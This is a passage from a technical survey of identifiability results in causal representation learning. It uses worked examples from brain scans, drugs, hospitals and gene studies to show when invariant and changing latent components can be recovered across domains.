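When there is only one invariant component, there is no second one to rotate it with, and the block is identifiable. By the theorem for n_s + 1 domains, ẑ_s is a function of z_s alone. At any fixed value of z_s, ẑ_c is then an invertible function of z_c, so it is either increasing or decreasing in z_c. In the alternative model, ẑ_c is independent of ẑ_s, so the distribution of ẑ_c does not depend on z_s, and neither does that of z_c.

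An increasing function that turns the distribution of z_c into that of ẑ_c must match their percentiles, sending the median to the median, the 90th percentile to the 90th, and so on. There is only one such function, and only one decreasing function, which sends the 90th percentile to the 10th. Neither depends on z_s, and by continuity the solution cannot switch between them as z_s varies, so ẑ_c is an invertible function of z_c alone. Domain variability fails in this case too, so it is not necessary for recovery.

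The argument needs ẑ_c to be independent of ẑ_s. Some methods only require ẑ_c to have the same distribution in every domain, and that is not enough even for one component. Let z_s lie between 0 and 1, with density

p_u(z_s) = 1 + a_u cos(2πz_s)

in domain u, where a_u is between −1 and 1. Let the estimate be a shear, which shifts z_c by an amount that depends on z_s:

ẑ_c = z_c + ε sin(2πz_s).

The points z_s and ½ − z_s (adding 1 if the result is negative) have the same value of sin(2πz_s) and opposite values of cos(2πz_s). Their densities, 1 + a_u cos(2πz_s) and 1 − a_u cos(2πz_s), add up to 2 in every domain. The sine therefore has the same distribution in every domain, and so does the shift, even though the distribution of z_s changes. The shift is also independent of z_c, so ẑ_c has the same distribution in every domain.

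The estimate ẑ_c still depends on z_s. If z_s rises from 0 to ¼ while ẑ_c stays fixed, the true z_c falls by ε. Requiring independence would rule out the shear, because the mean of ẑ_c is higher by ε at z_s = ¼ than at z_s = 0. A further domain could also rule it out. If z_s had density 1 + b sin(2πz_s) there, the mean of ẑ_c would shift by εb/2. The shear therefore works only for a special family of domains, whereas the rotation works for any.

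*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler shear, which adds an arbitrary function of z_s to z_c and adjusts the mixing function to compensate. With z_s² as the function, two states that share z_c = 2 but have z_s = 1 and z_s = 2 get estimates of z_c of 3 and 6. This proves that fitting the observations does not determine the split between the blocks. But in most cases the distribution of such an estimate would change from domain to domain, so comparing domains would expose the shear.

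### Independent blocks and two domains

Shrestha and Fu aim to relax the theorem of Kong and colleagues. They assume that the blocks z_c and z_s are independent of each other, but allow dependence within each block. Their method looks for an invertible encoder whose estimate of z_c has the same distribution in all domains and is independent of its estimate of z_s within each domain. They conclude that, under domain variability, this encoder recovers both blocks from as few as two domains.

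The rotation passes both tests, so the conclusion is false for two or more invariant components. With one invariant component, the claim about two domains still fails if two components change. Suppose attention and movement are independent Gaussians with mean 0. Each has variance 1 in one subject and variance 4 in the other, and vision is the only invariant component. We can now rotate the changing block by an angle that depends on vision:

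ẑ_s = R(θ(z_1)) z_s and ẑ_c = z_1.

At every value of vision, ẑ_s has the same round Gaussian distribution as z_s, so the blocks stay independent and the model fits both subjects. This time the estimate of vision is correct, but ẑ_s is a function of vision as well as of z_s. A third subject in whom only movement varies more would rule out the rotation, which matches the requirement of n_s + 1 domains. Two domains are enough in the smallest case, with one invariant and one changing component.

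A second theorem in Shrestha and Fu's paper covers the case where n_c and n_s are unknown. If the encoder allows too many changing components, it can put all the information into ẑ_s and make ẑ_c constant, which passes both tests. They prevent this by choosing the solution in which ẑ_s has the fewest active coordinates. This solves the problem of spare coordinates but does not rule out the rotation, which uses as many coordinates as the true solution.

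### Equal values and equal distributions

Recovering the invariant block z_c is difficult because unpaired domains share only its distribution, whereas paired samples share its actual value. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) covers both cases. Its general theorem assumes that some property of z_c is the same across several datasets, which can be its value, its distribution, or its distribution given the previous time step. If an encoder's output shares that property and keeps all the information about z_c, the encoder identifies z_c as a block.

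The theorem also requires the property to break for any function whose output depends on a component outside the invariant block. When the property is equal distributions, the rotation violates this condition. A simpler violation uses a different function in each dataset, which the condition allows. The percentile of attention within each subject's own distribution depends entirely on attention, yet it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every subject. The condition can therefore never hold for unpaired domains with continuous changing components. Yao and colleagues present it as crucial and show that identification fails without it, but for unpaired domains it assumes away the main difficulty.

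They also ran a simulation with three causally linked Gaussian components, in which they changed the distribution of the middle one and matched the distribution of the estimated block across datasets. A regression on the estimated block recovered the two unchanged components with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87, and the changed one with only 0.07. The scores for the unchanged components are more informative than the low score for the changed one. In a model with independent blocks, a rotated estimate would also score close to zero for the changed component, so the 0.07 alone does not show that this component stayed out of the estimated block.

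The same paper proves that the components outside the invariant block are not identifiable in general, because the theorem does not constrain them. This is consistent with the result that n_s + 1 domains identify the changing block, because the two results use different information. Yao and colleagues use only what stays the same, whereas the earlier proof uses how the densities of the changing components differ between domains. They note that their framework does not directly include that line of work.

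As an exception, they say the remaining components can be identified, but only if these components are independent of the invariant block and the encoder loses no information. These conditions are not sufficient when two or more components vary, because rotating the changing block by an angle that depends on z_c, as in the example with attention and movement, satisfies both. Paired samples with no further assumptions therefore determine the invariant block but not always the changing one, while suitably different unpaired domains determine the changing block but not always the invariant one.

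### Paired samples

Paired samples arise naturally when researchers make them, for instance by cropping or recolouring a photograph. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, study this case. The encoder must give both members of a pair the same estimate ẑ_c. Applied to the rotation, this requires

R(θ(z_s)) z_c = R(θ(z_s′)) z_c,

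where z_s and z_s′ are the changing components of the two members. Unless z_c is zero, the two angles must be equal up to full turns. If z_s and z_s′ vary freely, θ has to be constant. What remains is a fixed rotation within the block, which block identification allows.

An encoder that gives every photograph the same output would satisfy the agreement requirement, so the method must also require the output to keep the information about z_c. According to Yao and colleagues, it is enough to maximize the output's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is.

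Hua and colleagues use pairs to recover both blocks. They need two kinds. Predictive pairs are successive states of a system in which every component is Gaussian with variance 1 and follows

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · noise,

with the same correlation ρ for all components. Training an encoder to predict the second state from the first then recovers all of z up to one orthogonal matrix Q. The reason is that nonlinear functions of z are harder to predict than z itself. For example, the correlation between successive values of a component is ρ, but between successive values of its square it is only ρ². A rotation whose angle depends on z_s is nonlinear, so this step rules it out.

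The matrix Q may still mix the blocks. The estimated invariant block is A_11 z_c + A_12 z_s, where A_11 and A_12 are blocks of Q. Invariant pairs share z_c, so their estimates of this block differ by A_12 (z_s − z_s′). If these differences z_s − z_s′ span the space of z_s, the estimates can agree in all pairs only if A_12 is zero. Since Q is orthogonal, the block of Q that maps z_c into the estimated changing block must then also be zero. Each block is therefore recovered up to its own rotation or reflection.

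This proof also gives an error bound. If the estimates in a pair differ by a mean squared distance of at most e, and the mean squared change in z_s is at least μ in every direction, then the size of A_12 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most √(e/μ). With e = 0.01 and μ = 0.25, the bound is 0.2. The bound becomes useless as μ approaches zero. Hua and colleagues give the example of a robot's camera whose viewpoint and lighting always change in a fixed combination. Another combination of the two then never changes, and the method cannot distinguish it from invariant content. Different pairs can change in different directions, so no single pair has to change in all of them.

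The assumption about dynamics is strong, since in brain scans it would require all networks to be Gaussian and fade at the same rate. Invariant pairs are also unavailable for data such as separate patient populations.

### Polynomial mixing

Restricting the mixing function is the other way to rule out the rotation when domains are unpaired. Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang do this in *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances* (2024). According to Yao and colleagues, the paper assumes that g is a polynomial of finite degree and identifies the invariant block up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant).

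To see why this helps, suppose the true g is linear. The mixing function of the rotated model then multiplies ẑ_1 and ẑ_2 by the cosine and sine of θ(ẑ_3). If this function has to be a polynomial, the cosine and sine must both be polynomials in ẑ_3. Their squares add up to 1 everywhere, so both are bounded, and a bounded polynomial is constant. The angle must therefore be constant too.

If the true and estimated mixing functions are polynomials of the same degree, and there are enough measurements to solve for the individual powers of the latent variables, then the estimated latent variables ẑ are polynomials in the true ones z, and vice versa. A nonlinear relation between z and ẑ would raise the degree of the mixing function, so the relation is affine.

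This reduces the problem to the linear one. The estimate has the form ẑ_c = Bz_c + Cz_s plus a constant, and its covariance contains the term CΛ_uCᵀ, where Λ_u is the covariance of the changing components z_s in domain u. If every changing component has a larger variance in one domain than in another, this term can be the same in both domains only if C is zero. A weak invariance, such as equal variances, is then enough to remove z_s from the estimate, without matching whole distributions.

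The guarantee depends on limiting the polynomial's degree, because over a bounded range of values a polynomial of high enough degree can approximate the rotated model as closely as we like. An analyst who chooses a flexible polynomial to be safe can therefore no longer rule out the false solutions. It is doubtful how far the result applies to images, since there is no obvious degree to choose.

### Orthogonal effects on the measurements

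Timilsina and colleagues restrict the Jacobian of g instead. They assume that, at every point, small changes in z_c and small changes in z_s move the observation in perpendicular directions, a condition they call content-style differential independence. The learned mixing function must satisfy the same condition. The variables z_c and z_s may still be statistically dependent.

Their proof uses domain variability to recover z_c, and orthogonality only to recover z_s. The first step is therefore no stronger than the theorem of Kong and colleagues. But orthogonality does rule out the rotation. In the simplest case, the three measurements are vision, hearing and attention themselves. In the rotated model, raising ẑ_3 while holding ẑ_c fixed changes attention but also moves vision and hearing along a circle. That movement lies in the plane of the invariant components, so the effects of changing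 ẑ_3 and ẑ_c are no longer perpendicular.

This suggests reversing the order of the proof. Suppose the blocks are independent and n_s + 1 suitable domains have identified z_s, so that z_s depends on ẑ_s alone, while z_c may depend on both ẑ_c and ẑ_s. Write J_c and J_s for the parts of the Jacobian of g that belong to z_c and z_s. By the chain rule, the effects of the estimated blocks on the observation are

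J_c · ∂z_c/∂ẑ_c and J_c · ∂z_c/∂ẑ_s + J_s · ∂z_s/∂ẑ_s.

These must be perpendicular, and J_s is already perpendicular to J_c. Since ∂z_c/∂ẑ_c is invertible, the condition reduces to J_cᵀJ_c · ∂z_c/∂ẑ_s = 0. The matrix J_cᵀJ_c is also invertible, so z_c does not depend on ẑ_s. Orthogonality thus recovers the invariant block without domain variability, but it requires the independence that Timilsina and colleagues wanted to avoid.

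Orthogonal Jacobians may also help to explain the good simulation scores of Kong and colleagues. They fitted their model with a variational autoencoder, and Timilsina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such networks tend towards orthogonal Jacobians under a Gaussian prior.

Without independence, a wrong solution can satisfy both orthogonality and equal distributions. Let the two measurements be z_c and z_s themselves. Suppose z_c has variance 1 in both subjects, while z_s has variance 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Their covariance is 0 in the first subject and −1 in the second. If all the variables are Gaussian, the blend (z_c + z_s)/√2 has variance 1 in both subjects, and so the same distribution as z_c. The blend (z_s − z_c)/√2 is orthogonal to it, so the pair satisfies both conditions. A third subject in which z_s has variance 3 and no covariance with z_c would rule out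 this solution. Enough varied domains would plausibly always rule out such solutions, but the published proof does not establish this.

The true effects will rarely be exactly perpendicular. Timilsina and colleagues bound the resulting error for the changing block. If the angle between the two sets of directions is at least 90° − ξ, then

‖∂ẑ_s/∂z_c‖ ≤ sin ξ · ‖J_c‖ / σ_min,

where the bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and σ_min is the smallest factor by which the learned mixing function stretches a change in ẑ_s. They conclude that inexact orthogonality does not affect the invariant block, but that again relies on domain variability.

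In the linear brain-scan example, the patterns of vision, hearing and attention are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). Attention makes an angle of 28 degrees with the plane of the other two, so ξ is 62 degrees and the bound allows a leak of up to 0.62. If we impose orthogonality anyway, with z_c known, the estimate of attention is z_3 + z_1/3 + z_2/2, which has a leak of 0.60. Comparing covariances, by contrast, recovered attention exactly.

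Orthogonality also depends on the units of the measurements, since rescaling one measurement changes the angles. The assumption is easier to defend when all measurements share a natural unit, such as pixel brightness. In experiments on animal faces, Timilsina and colleagues found that a generator trained without the orthogonality term could change the animal's breed when they varied only the pose.

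## When different components change in different domains

The earlier sections assume that one fixed set of components changes across domains. Often, though, each domain has its own small set of changing components. For example, one drug may affect vision and hearing, and another attention and movement. The pattern of which components change in which domains can then separate components that the earlier theorems leave mixed.

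### Intersecting the changed sets

Suppose that four groups of subjects each take a different drug and a base group takes none. The drugs affect these networks:

| Component | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Drug D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, vision | changes | – | – | changes |
| 2, hearing | changes | changes | – | – |
| 3, attention | – | changes | changes | – |
| 4, movement | – | – | changes | changes |

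The sets of components that change are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}. By the earlier theorem for blocks, data on drug A can identify vision and hearing as a block, and data on drug B can identify hearing and attention as a block. An estimated component in both blocks can depend only on what the blocks share, which is hearing. Each of the other components is also the only one that two of the sets share, so the same argument applies to it.

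This argument intersects the sets of components that change, because unpaired domains determine those blocks. Intersecting the sets of components that stay fixed would rely on the theorem of Yao and colleagues, and unpaired domains cannot meet its condition.

The analyst usually does not know the table, and a false model has its own table. The analyst therefore chooses, among the models that fit, one whose table has the fewest marks. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, developed this idea for exponential families of order 1, such as Gaussians with a fixed variance. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, extended it to general distributions. They draw the table as a graph, with an arrow from each domain or action to every component it changes.

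Counting marks helps, for example, when the components are Gaussian and only their means shift. Suppose attention and movement each have variance 1, one drug raises the mean of attention by 2, and another raises the mean of movement by 2. Without further assumptions, we cannot rule out a rotation of the two components, however many domains we observe. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each drug shifts the means of both new components by √2 in absolute value, so the rotated table has four marks, while the true one has two. Every other rotation also gives four marks, unless it only swaps the components or flips their signs.

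### Why no table has fewer marks than the true one

The proof uses the same first derivatives as the theorem for blocks. Let z = φ(ẑ) again be the map from estimated to true components. Differentiating the log-ratio between domain u and the base domain with respect to ẑ_j gives

d̂_j′(ẑ_j, u) = Σ d_i′(z_i, u) · ∂z_i/∂ẑ_j,

where the sum runs over the components that truly change in domain u.

Suppose the same set S of components changes in several domains, and these domains give as many independent equations as S has members. If the model does not mark ẑ_j as changing in these domains, the left side of every equation is zero, so ∂z_i/∂ẑ_j must be zero for every i in S. A true component in S can therefore depend only on estimated components that the model marks as changing in these domains.

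Because φ is invertible, we can pair each true component with a different estimated component on which it depends. The determinant of the Jacobian is nonzero, and it is a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and column, so at least one product has no zero entries. The model's table must mark the partner of every component in S, since otherwise the derivative between the two would be zero. After relabelling, this table therefore contains every mark in the true table. No model that fits can have fewer marks than the true table, and one with the same number has the same table up to relabelling.

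Each component in S then depends only on estimated components in S. Applying this to all the sets that contain component i shows that z_i depends on ẑ_j only if j belongs to all of them. Every component is recovered individually if, for each i,

∩ S_u = {i},

where the intersection runs over the domains that change component i. This is the graphical criterion, and the table of drugs satisfies it.

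### What the theorem assumes

Sufficient influence is the condition that a set's domains give enough independent equations. In data without time structure, one domain is enough for a set with one member but not for a larger set. Suppose that drug A raises the means of vision (z_1) and hearing (z_2) by 2 each. Then (z_1 + z_2)/√2 rises by 2√2, while (z_1 − z_2)/√2 does not change. A false model that uses these two blends as its components needs only one mark in the table, while the true model needs two, so choosing the sparsest table gives the wrong answer.

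A second domain that changes the same pair of components in a different proportion solves this. The analyst has to know that both domains change the same components, but does not need to know which ones. Two doses of one drug might qualify, if the higher dose does not scale up both effects by the same factor.

Each set thus needs as many domains as it has members, so the total is the number of marks in the table plus one for the base. The four drugs need nine domains, the same as the 2n_s + 1 of the earlier theorem. The sparse theorem needs fewer when each domain changes a single component, for example five instead of nine for four components. With pairs, its advantage is that it covers kinds of change that the earlier theorem does not. The earlier theorem does not apply to Gaussian components when only their means shift, but the sparse theorem can separate all four with nine suitable domains.

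Time series can supply the variety that a single domain lacks. In an example from Lachapelle and colleagues, an intervention switches off part of the dynamics of the components it targets. Its effect depends on the previous state, so the same intervention produces many different shifts. When the domain label is a continuous action a, such as the torque on a robot's wheels, the condition fails if a shifts two component means linearly, because they always move in the same proportion. The condition holds if a shifts one mean by a and the other by a².

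The components must be independent of one another given the domain and the past. They may influence each other from one time step to the next, but not within a step. Lachapelle and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when the sampling is fast enough. Without time structure, the assumption is that the components are independent within each domain, as in the earlier theorems.

Sparse influences between latent variables over time can also replace multiple domains. For example, a video might show a tree, a robot and a ball, where the tree can stop the robot and both can deflect the ball, but the ball moves neither. The three positions can then be recovered separately, because each depends on its own past and no two influence each other in both directions. If the robot follows the ball, the theorem allows their positions to remain mixed. Without actions or domains, the result requires either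 that the next state depend on more than the current one or that its distribution belong to an exponential family of order 1.

### What stays mixed when the criterion fails

When the criterion fails, the theorem still gives partial recovery. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien state that z_i does not depend on ẑ_j if some action targets component i but not component j.

If we drop drug D, vision changes only under drug A, which also changes hearing, so the rule allows vision to depend on the estimate of hearing. For the same reason, movement may depend on the estimate of attention. We still recover hearing and attention individually.

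When the components are independent, the percentile argument used earlier for a single invariant component shows that vision depends only on its own estimate, and the same holds for movement. In general, a component that has a row of the table to itself can then be recovered, even if the graphical criterion fails.

Components with identical rows are harder to separate. Suppose the changed sets are {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4}. Attention and movement each have a distinct row, but vision and hearing change in exactly the same domains. If only the means of these Gaussian components shift, we can mix vision and hearing by a rotation without changing the table or the fit, so we can identify them only as a block. If their variances change too, we may still be able to separate them using the theorem that requires 2n_s + 1 domains.

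### How well the sparsity constraint works

Lachapelle and colleagues fit the model with a variational autoencoder. Each possible mark is a random switch whose probability the network learns, and a constraint limits the expected number of marks. Training starts with every mark allowed, and the limit tightens over the first half of the run to keep the network from settling on a sparse table too early.

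In one experiment, they simulated ten components and ten actions with a random neural network as the mixing function. They varied the probability that an action affects a component:

| Probability of a mark | MCC without the constraint | MCC with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The constraint helps most at intermediate densities. At 10%, a component has a 35% chance of responding to no action, so there is little to identify it by. At 90%, almost every action changes almost every component, so the intersections are large.

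These scores come from runs that set the limit to the true number of marks, which an analyst would not know. In other simulations, a selection method that does not use the true components chose a reasonable limit, but not always the best one. On one pattern that meets the graphical criterion, the MCC was close to 1 when the sufficient influence condition held. When it failed, the MCC was 0.86 with the constraint and 0.62 without it.

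MCC cannot reach 1 for patterns that allow only partial recovery. For these patterns, each true component was predicted by regression from only the estimates it can depend on under the theory. The regression score was nearly perfect at some sparsity level in all four datasets, which supports the theory's account of which components stay mixed.

### Sparsity in the mixing function

The intersection argument also works with measurements in place of domains. Suppose each measurement depends on only a few components. The structural sparsity assumption of Zheng, Ng and Zhang is that, for every component, some group of measurements has that component and no other in common. A single component that affects every measurement violates this assumption. For example, if head motion alters every signal in a scan, any group of measurements has head motion in common, so no other component can be isolated.

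In *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) combine this kind of sparsity with changes between domains, so that each can help where the other is insufficient. The three-source scan from the linear sections shows how this can work. Attention affects all three measurements, and vision and hearing affect two each, so the mixing matrix has seven nonzero entries. With one subject and Gaussian sources of variance 1, choosing the sparsest model gives a false one, because a suitable rotation of the sources makes any 3 × 3 matrix triangular, with at most six nonzero entries.

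Adding a second subject, whose attention varies more, lets us identify the attention component. The only remaining ambiguity is a rotation of vision and hearing. Any such rotation adds at least one nonzero entry to the mixing matrix unless it only swaps the two or flips their signs, so the sparsest mixing matrix is the true one, up to those changes. Identifying all the components this way requires both the second subject and sparsity.

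For nonlinear mixing, Li and colleagues assume smooth, positive densities, independent components within each domain, and a fitted model with the fewest possible links between components and measurements. They take two separate groups of measurements and consider the components that affect the first group but not the second. If there are m such components, 2m + 1 suitably different domains are enough to identify each of them. With ten components in total and m never above two, five domains are enough instead of 21. If every component affects every measurement, no such groups exist and the theorem requires 2n + 1 domains, where n is the total number of components. Unlike the theorem of Kong and colleagues, this one does not require dividing the components into invariant and changing ones.

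The sparse mixing assumption does not guarantee the condition used in the proof. The first theorem, which the second builds on, applies when an estimated component does not depend on some measurement. This is a condition on the unmixing function, not the mixing function. For example, if x_1 = z_1 and x_2 = z_1 + z_2, then z_2 has no effect on x_1, but computing z_2 = x_2 − x_1 still requires x_1. The guarantee therefore covers fewer mixtures than the sparse mixing assumption would imply.

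In simulations, their autoencoder used a sparsity penalty on the derivatives of the measurements with respect to the components. With two domains its MCC was 0.953, against 0.869 for the method of Kong and colleagues. With eight domains the scores were 0.971 and 0.959, so the penalty helped most when there were few domains. The theorem does not cover the two-domain result, because it requires at least three domains even for m = 1. The range of scores is also narrow, since a standard autoencoder that ignores domain labels scored 0.81 with two domains. With a single domain, the method did poorly with or without the penalty.

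### Latent concepts

Image collections are often labelled by object class instead of domain. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses a table of which concepts each class has, where concepts are latent components that people can interpret. For example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "ocean" and "shell". The sparsity is in this table, and the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function.

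Their basic theorem compares two classes and shows that the estimates of concepts unique to one class do not depend on any concept of the other. The estimates of "predator" and "sleek body" may mix with each other, but not with "ocean" or "shell". A corollary extends this to a concept that belongs to only one of a larger set of classes. Comparing classes locally makes it possible to recover some concepts even when others do not vary enough.

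The fitted model must match the data in every class and have no more links between classes and concepts than the true model. Each class must also move its concepts in as many independent directions as it has concepts. When a class moves the true concepts, only the estimated concepts that the fitted model assigns to that class may move.

The second condition excludes some models that no other condition excludes. For example, suppose two concepts are Gaussian with mean 0, with variance 4 in sharks and variance 1 in other animals, and a third concept changes only in turtles. Rotating the two shark concepts by an angle that depends on the turtle concept leaves every class's distribution and the table's marks unchanged, but it makes the estimated shark concepts depend on the turtle concept. Zheng and colleagues call the second condition mild, but it concerns how an individual observation would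 change if its class changed, which we don't observe in unpaired images.

### Factors shared between studies

Medical researchers often want to know which patterns of gene activity are common to several diseases and which are specific to one. Moran and Krishnan (2026), in *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis*, treat each study as a domain and model gene j for patient i as

x_ij = f_j(w_j ⊙ z_i) + noise.

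Here z_i contains the patient's latent components, or factors, and ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication. The weights w_j determine which factors affect gene j. Shared factors have the same links to genes in every study, while factors specific to one study are zero in the others. All active factors have a standard normal distribution.

In one illustration, two studies share one factor, and each has two of its own. The two factors specific to study 1 can be separated by their sparse links to genes, but not by the pattern of studies, because their rows in the table of studies are identical. Sparse links also help separate shared factors, which differences between studies cannot do because the distribution of these factors never changes. Suppose a gene depends on only one of two shared factors. If we rotate those two factors by an angle that depends on a third, the gene depends on all three, so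 this false model has more links than the true one.

Earlier linear versions of the model had a different ambiguity, because setting the shared factors to zero and letting each study's own factors carry the whole signal fits just as well. Preferring models with few links helps avoid this solution, which needs a separate copy of the shared links for every study. Moran and Krishnan prove that their model identifies each factor up to an invertible rescaling, and also identifies which links are shared and which are specific to a study. The analyst does not need to know the number of factors, because the method starts with too many and uses a prior that encourages the links of superfluous ones to shrink to zero.

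They applied the method to gene activity in blood platelets from patients with different diseases and report that it recovers meaningful factors. Their evidence is that the groups of genes are interpretable, which is weaker than a test against known factors would be.

### Dense shifts and dense mixing

The main objection to all these methods is that real changes and mixing may not be sparse. In brain scans, many sources may change at once, and in a photograph, lighting can affect every pixel. Li and colleagues write that the assumption of sparse mixing is usually at least partly violated in practice.

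For changes between domains, a denser table mainly increases the number of domains needed. The proof for mechanism sparsity requires the domains to vary enough, but it does not require the true table to be sparse. Given enough variation, the sparsest table that fits is the true one even if it is nearly full, and the rule for partial recovery still describes which components stay mixed. In data without time structure, ten sets of nine components each would require 91 domains, compared with 21 for the theorem that does not use sparsity.

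Changes that are almost sparse cause only small errors. If a drug raises mean vision by 2 and mean hearing by 0.02, the sparsest model may represent the combined shift as a change in one component. That component's axis is then tilted by about half a degree, so the estimate of vision contains about 1% of hearing.

Dense mixing is riskier because the sparsest mixing function may not be the true one, as the scan with one subject showed. The sparsity assumption is most defensible for gene activity, where each gene takes part in only a few processes. For scans and photographs, a component that affects every measurement is less of a problem if it also changes between domains. In the three-source scan, attention affected all three measurements, but the second subject made it possible to remove attention before using sparsity to separate the other two sources.

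## When latent components depend on one another

Most of the results so far assume that the components are independent within each domain. But latent variables often cause one another, so a change in one can alter many others. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) defines causal representation learning as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations, such as pixels. The analyst now has to recover both the latent variables and the graph of which variable causes which.

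### One changed mechanism, three changed variables

Suppose that salt intake (z_1) raises blood pressure (z_2), which damages the kidneys (z_3). In suitable units,

z_1 = ε_1, z_2 = z_1 + ε_2, z_3 = z_2 + ε_3,

where the noise terms ε_i are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes. In hospital 0, the three variables have variances 1, 2 and 3. Hospital 1 serves people with more varied diets, so z_1 has variance 4 there, and everything else works as before. The variances are now 4, 5 and 6. All three distributions have changed, although only one mechanism has.

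If only the mechanism of z_2 had changed, z_1 would have kept its distribution, but z_2 and z_3 would not have. Barring coincidences, a variable keeps its distribution only if its own mechanism and those of all its direct and indirect causes stay the same. No variable keeps its distribution between the two hospitals, so there is no invariant block, even though two of the three mechanisms are invariant. The correlation between z_1 and z_2 also rises from 0.71 to 0.89, which violates MuDo-CoM's assumption that correlations are fixed.

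Ahuja and colleagues point out that even when a domain changes several mechanisms at once, some latent variables often keep a property such as their variance or range. Their method for polynomial mixing relies on this weak invariance.

The linear methods from the earlier sections do find something invariant here, but it is not one of the three variables. Each variance and covariance of z rises by 3 between the hospitals, so for a linear mixture x = Az the difference is

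Σ_1 − Σ_0 = 3aaᵀ,

where a is the sum of the columns of A. This matrix has rank 1, so the analyst concludes that one component changes and two do not. That is true of the noise terms. The changing component is ε_1, and the invariant block contains ε_2 = z_2 − z_1 and ε_3 = z_3 − z_2. The analyst has recovered the part of blood pressure that salt does not explain, instead of blood pressure itself.

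Adding more domains in which only the noise varies would not help recover z. In all of them, z is the same linear function of ε, so a model with independent components and no causal links fits as well as the true one. Recovering z requires domains in which the causal links change.

### The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis

Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, state the hypothesis that distributions shift between environments because a small number of mechanisms change. Their formal version is weaker, requiring only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not. They use it to find the causal graph among observed variables.

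A single domain often cannot determine that graph. If an analyst could measure salt intake, blood pressure and kidney damage, the data would show that z_1 and z_3 are independent given z_2. That fits the true chain, the reversed chain z_3 → z_2 → z_1, and the fork z_1 ← z_2 → z_3. Each graph breaks the joint distribution into different conditional distributions, and we can count how many of these change between two hospitals:

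| Graph | Only z_1's mechanism changes | Only z_2's mechanism changes | Only z_3's mechanism changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (true) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fork | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed chain | 3 | 3 | 2 |

For example, the reversed chain predicts z_2 from z_3 with a slope of 2/3 in hospital 0 and 5/6 in hospital 1, so this conditional distribution changes even though the mechanisms of z_2 and z_3 do not. Perry and colleagues prove that the true graph never has more changes than any other graph, but it can tie with one, as the last column shows, so the analyst may need several environments. If all three mechanisms changed at once, every graph would score 3 and the comparison would be uninformative.

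Their Mechanism Shift Score adds up these counts over all pairs of environments. Comparing pairs matters because changes that are sparse between any two hospitals can cover every mechanism once the analyst pools ten of them. Suppose that each mechanism differs between two environments with probability ρ, independently of the others, and that M graphs are compatible with the independences in the data. With n environments, the true graph has the lowest score with probability at least

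1 − M(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋,

where the brackets around n/2 mean rounding down. For the three graphs above and ρ = 0.5, 30 environments guarantee a probability of 95%. For ρ = 0.1 or ρ = 0.9 it takes 88, because changes that are very rare or very common are equally unhelpful.

The argument assumes that effects never cancel. Suppose blood pressure, z_2, were z_1 + ε_2 in one hospital and −z_1 + ε_2 in the other. Its distribution would be the same in both, so the graphs z_1 → z_2 and z_2 → z_1 would each have one change. The argument also assumes that no hidden variable affects two measured ones within an environment.

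Perry and colleagues tried the method on measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions. Most of the directions it found match the accepted network, and the mismatches occur where researchers suspect feedback loops or disagree with one another. Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, prove for two variables that a change in the cause's distribution alone, or in the effect's mechanism alone, is enough to determine the causal direction. An earlier theorem required both to change.

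When the variables are latent, the analyst also has to choose which variables' mechanisms to count, and counting alone can favour the wrong variables. In the hospital example, the noise terms have one changed mechanism, just like the true variables, and fewer causal links.

### Linear mixing with changing links

In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) drop the requirement that few mechanisms change. In their linear model, every environment has the same causal graph and mixing matrix, but the strengths of the links and the sizes of the noise terms can differ freely. They assume that at most one noise term is Gaussian and that no two have the same distribution.

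The hospital example shows how the method works. Let a_k and c_k be the strengths of the links z_1 → z_2 and z_2 → z_3 in environment k. The noise terms are then multiples of

z_1, z_2 − a_k z_1 and z_3 − c_k z_2.

Independent component analysis recovers the noise terms in each environment, and the analyst matches them across environments by their distributions, as Sturma and colleagues do. The noise term of z_1 is the same in all environments, up to scale, so z_1 has no causes. The noise term of z_2 is a different combination of z_1 and z_2 in each environment, so its versions across environments span a plane containing both. Likewise, the versions of the noise term of z_3 span a plane containing z_2 and z_3. The two planes intersect only along z_2, which isolates z_2.

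Nothing isolates z_3 in this way, because it has no effects of its own. The analyst could replace it by v_3 = z_2 + z_3, which satisfies

v_3 = (c_k + 1)z_2 + ε_3.

The graph is the same, and each link is stronger by 1. Data from environments of this kind cannot distinguish kidney damage from the sum of kidney damage and blood pressure.

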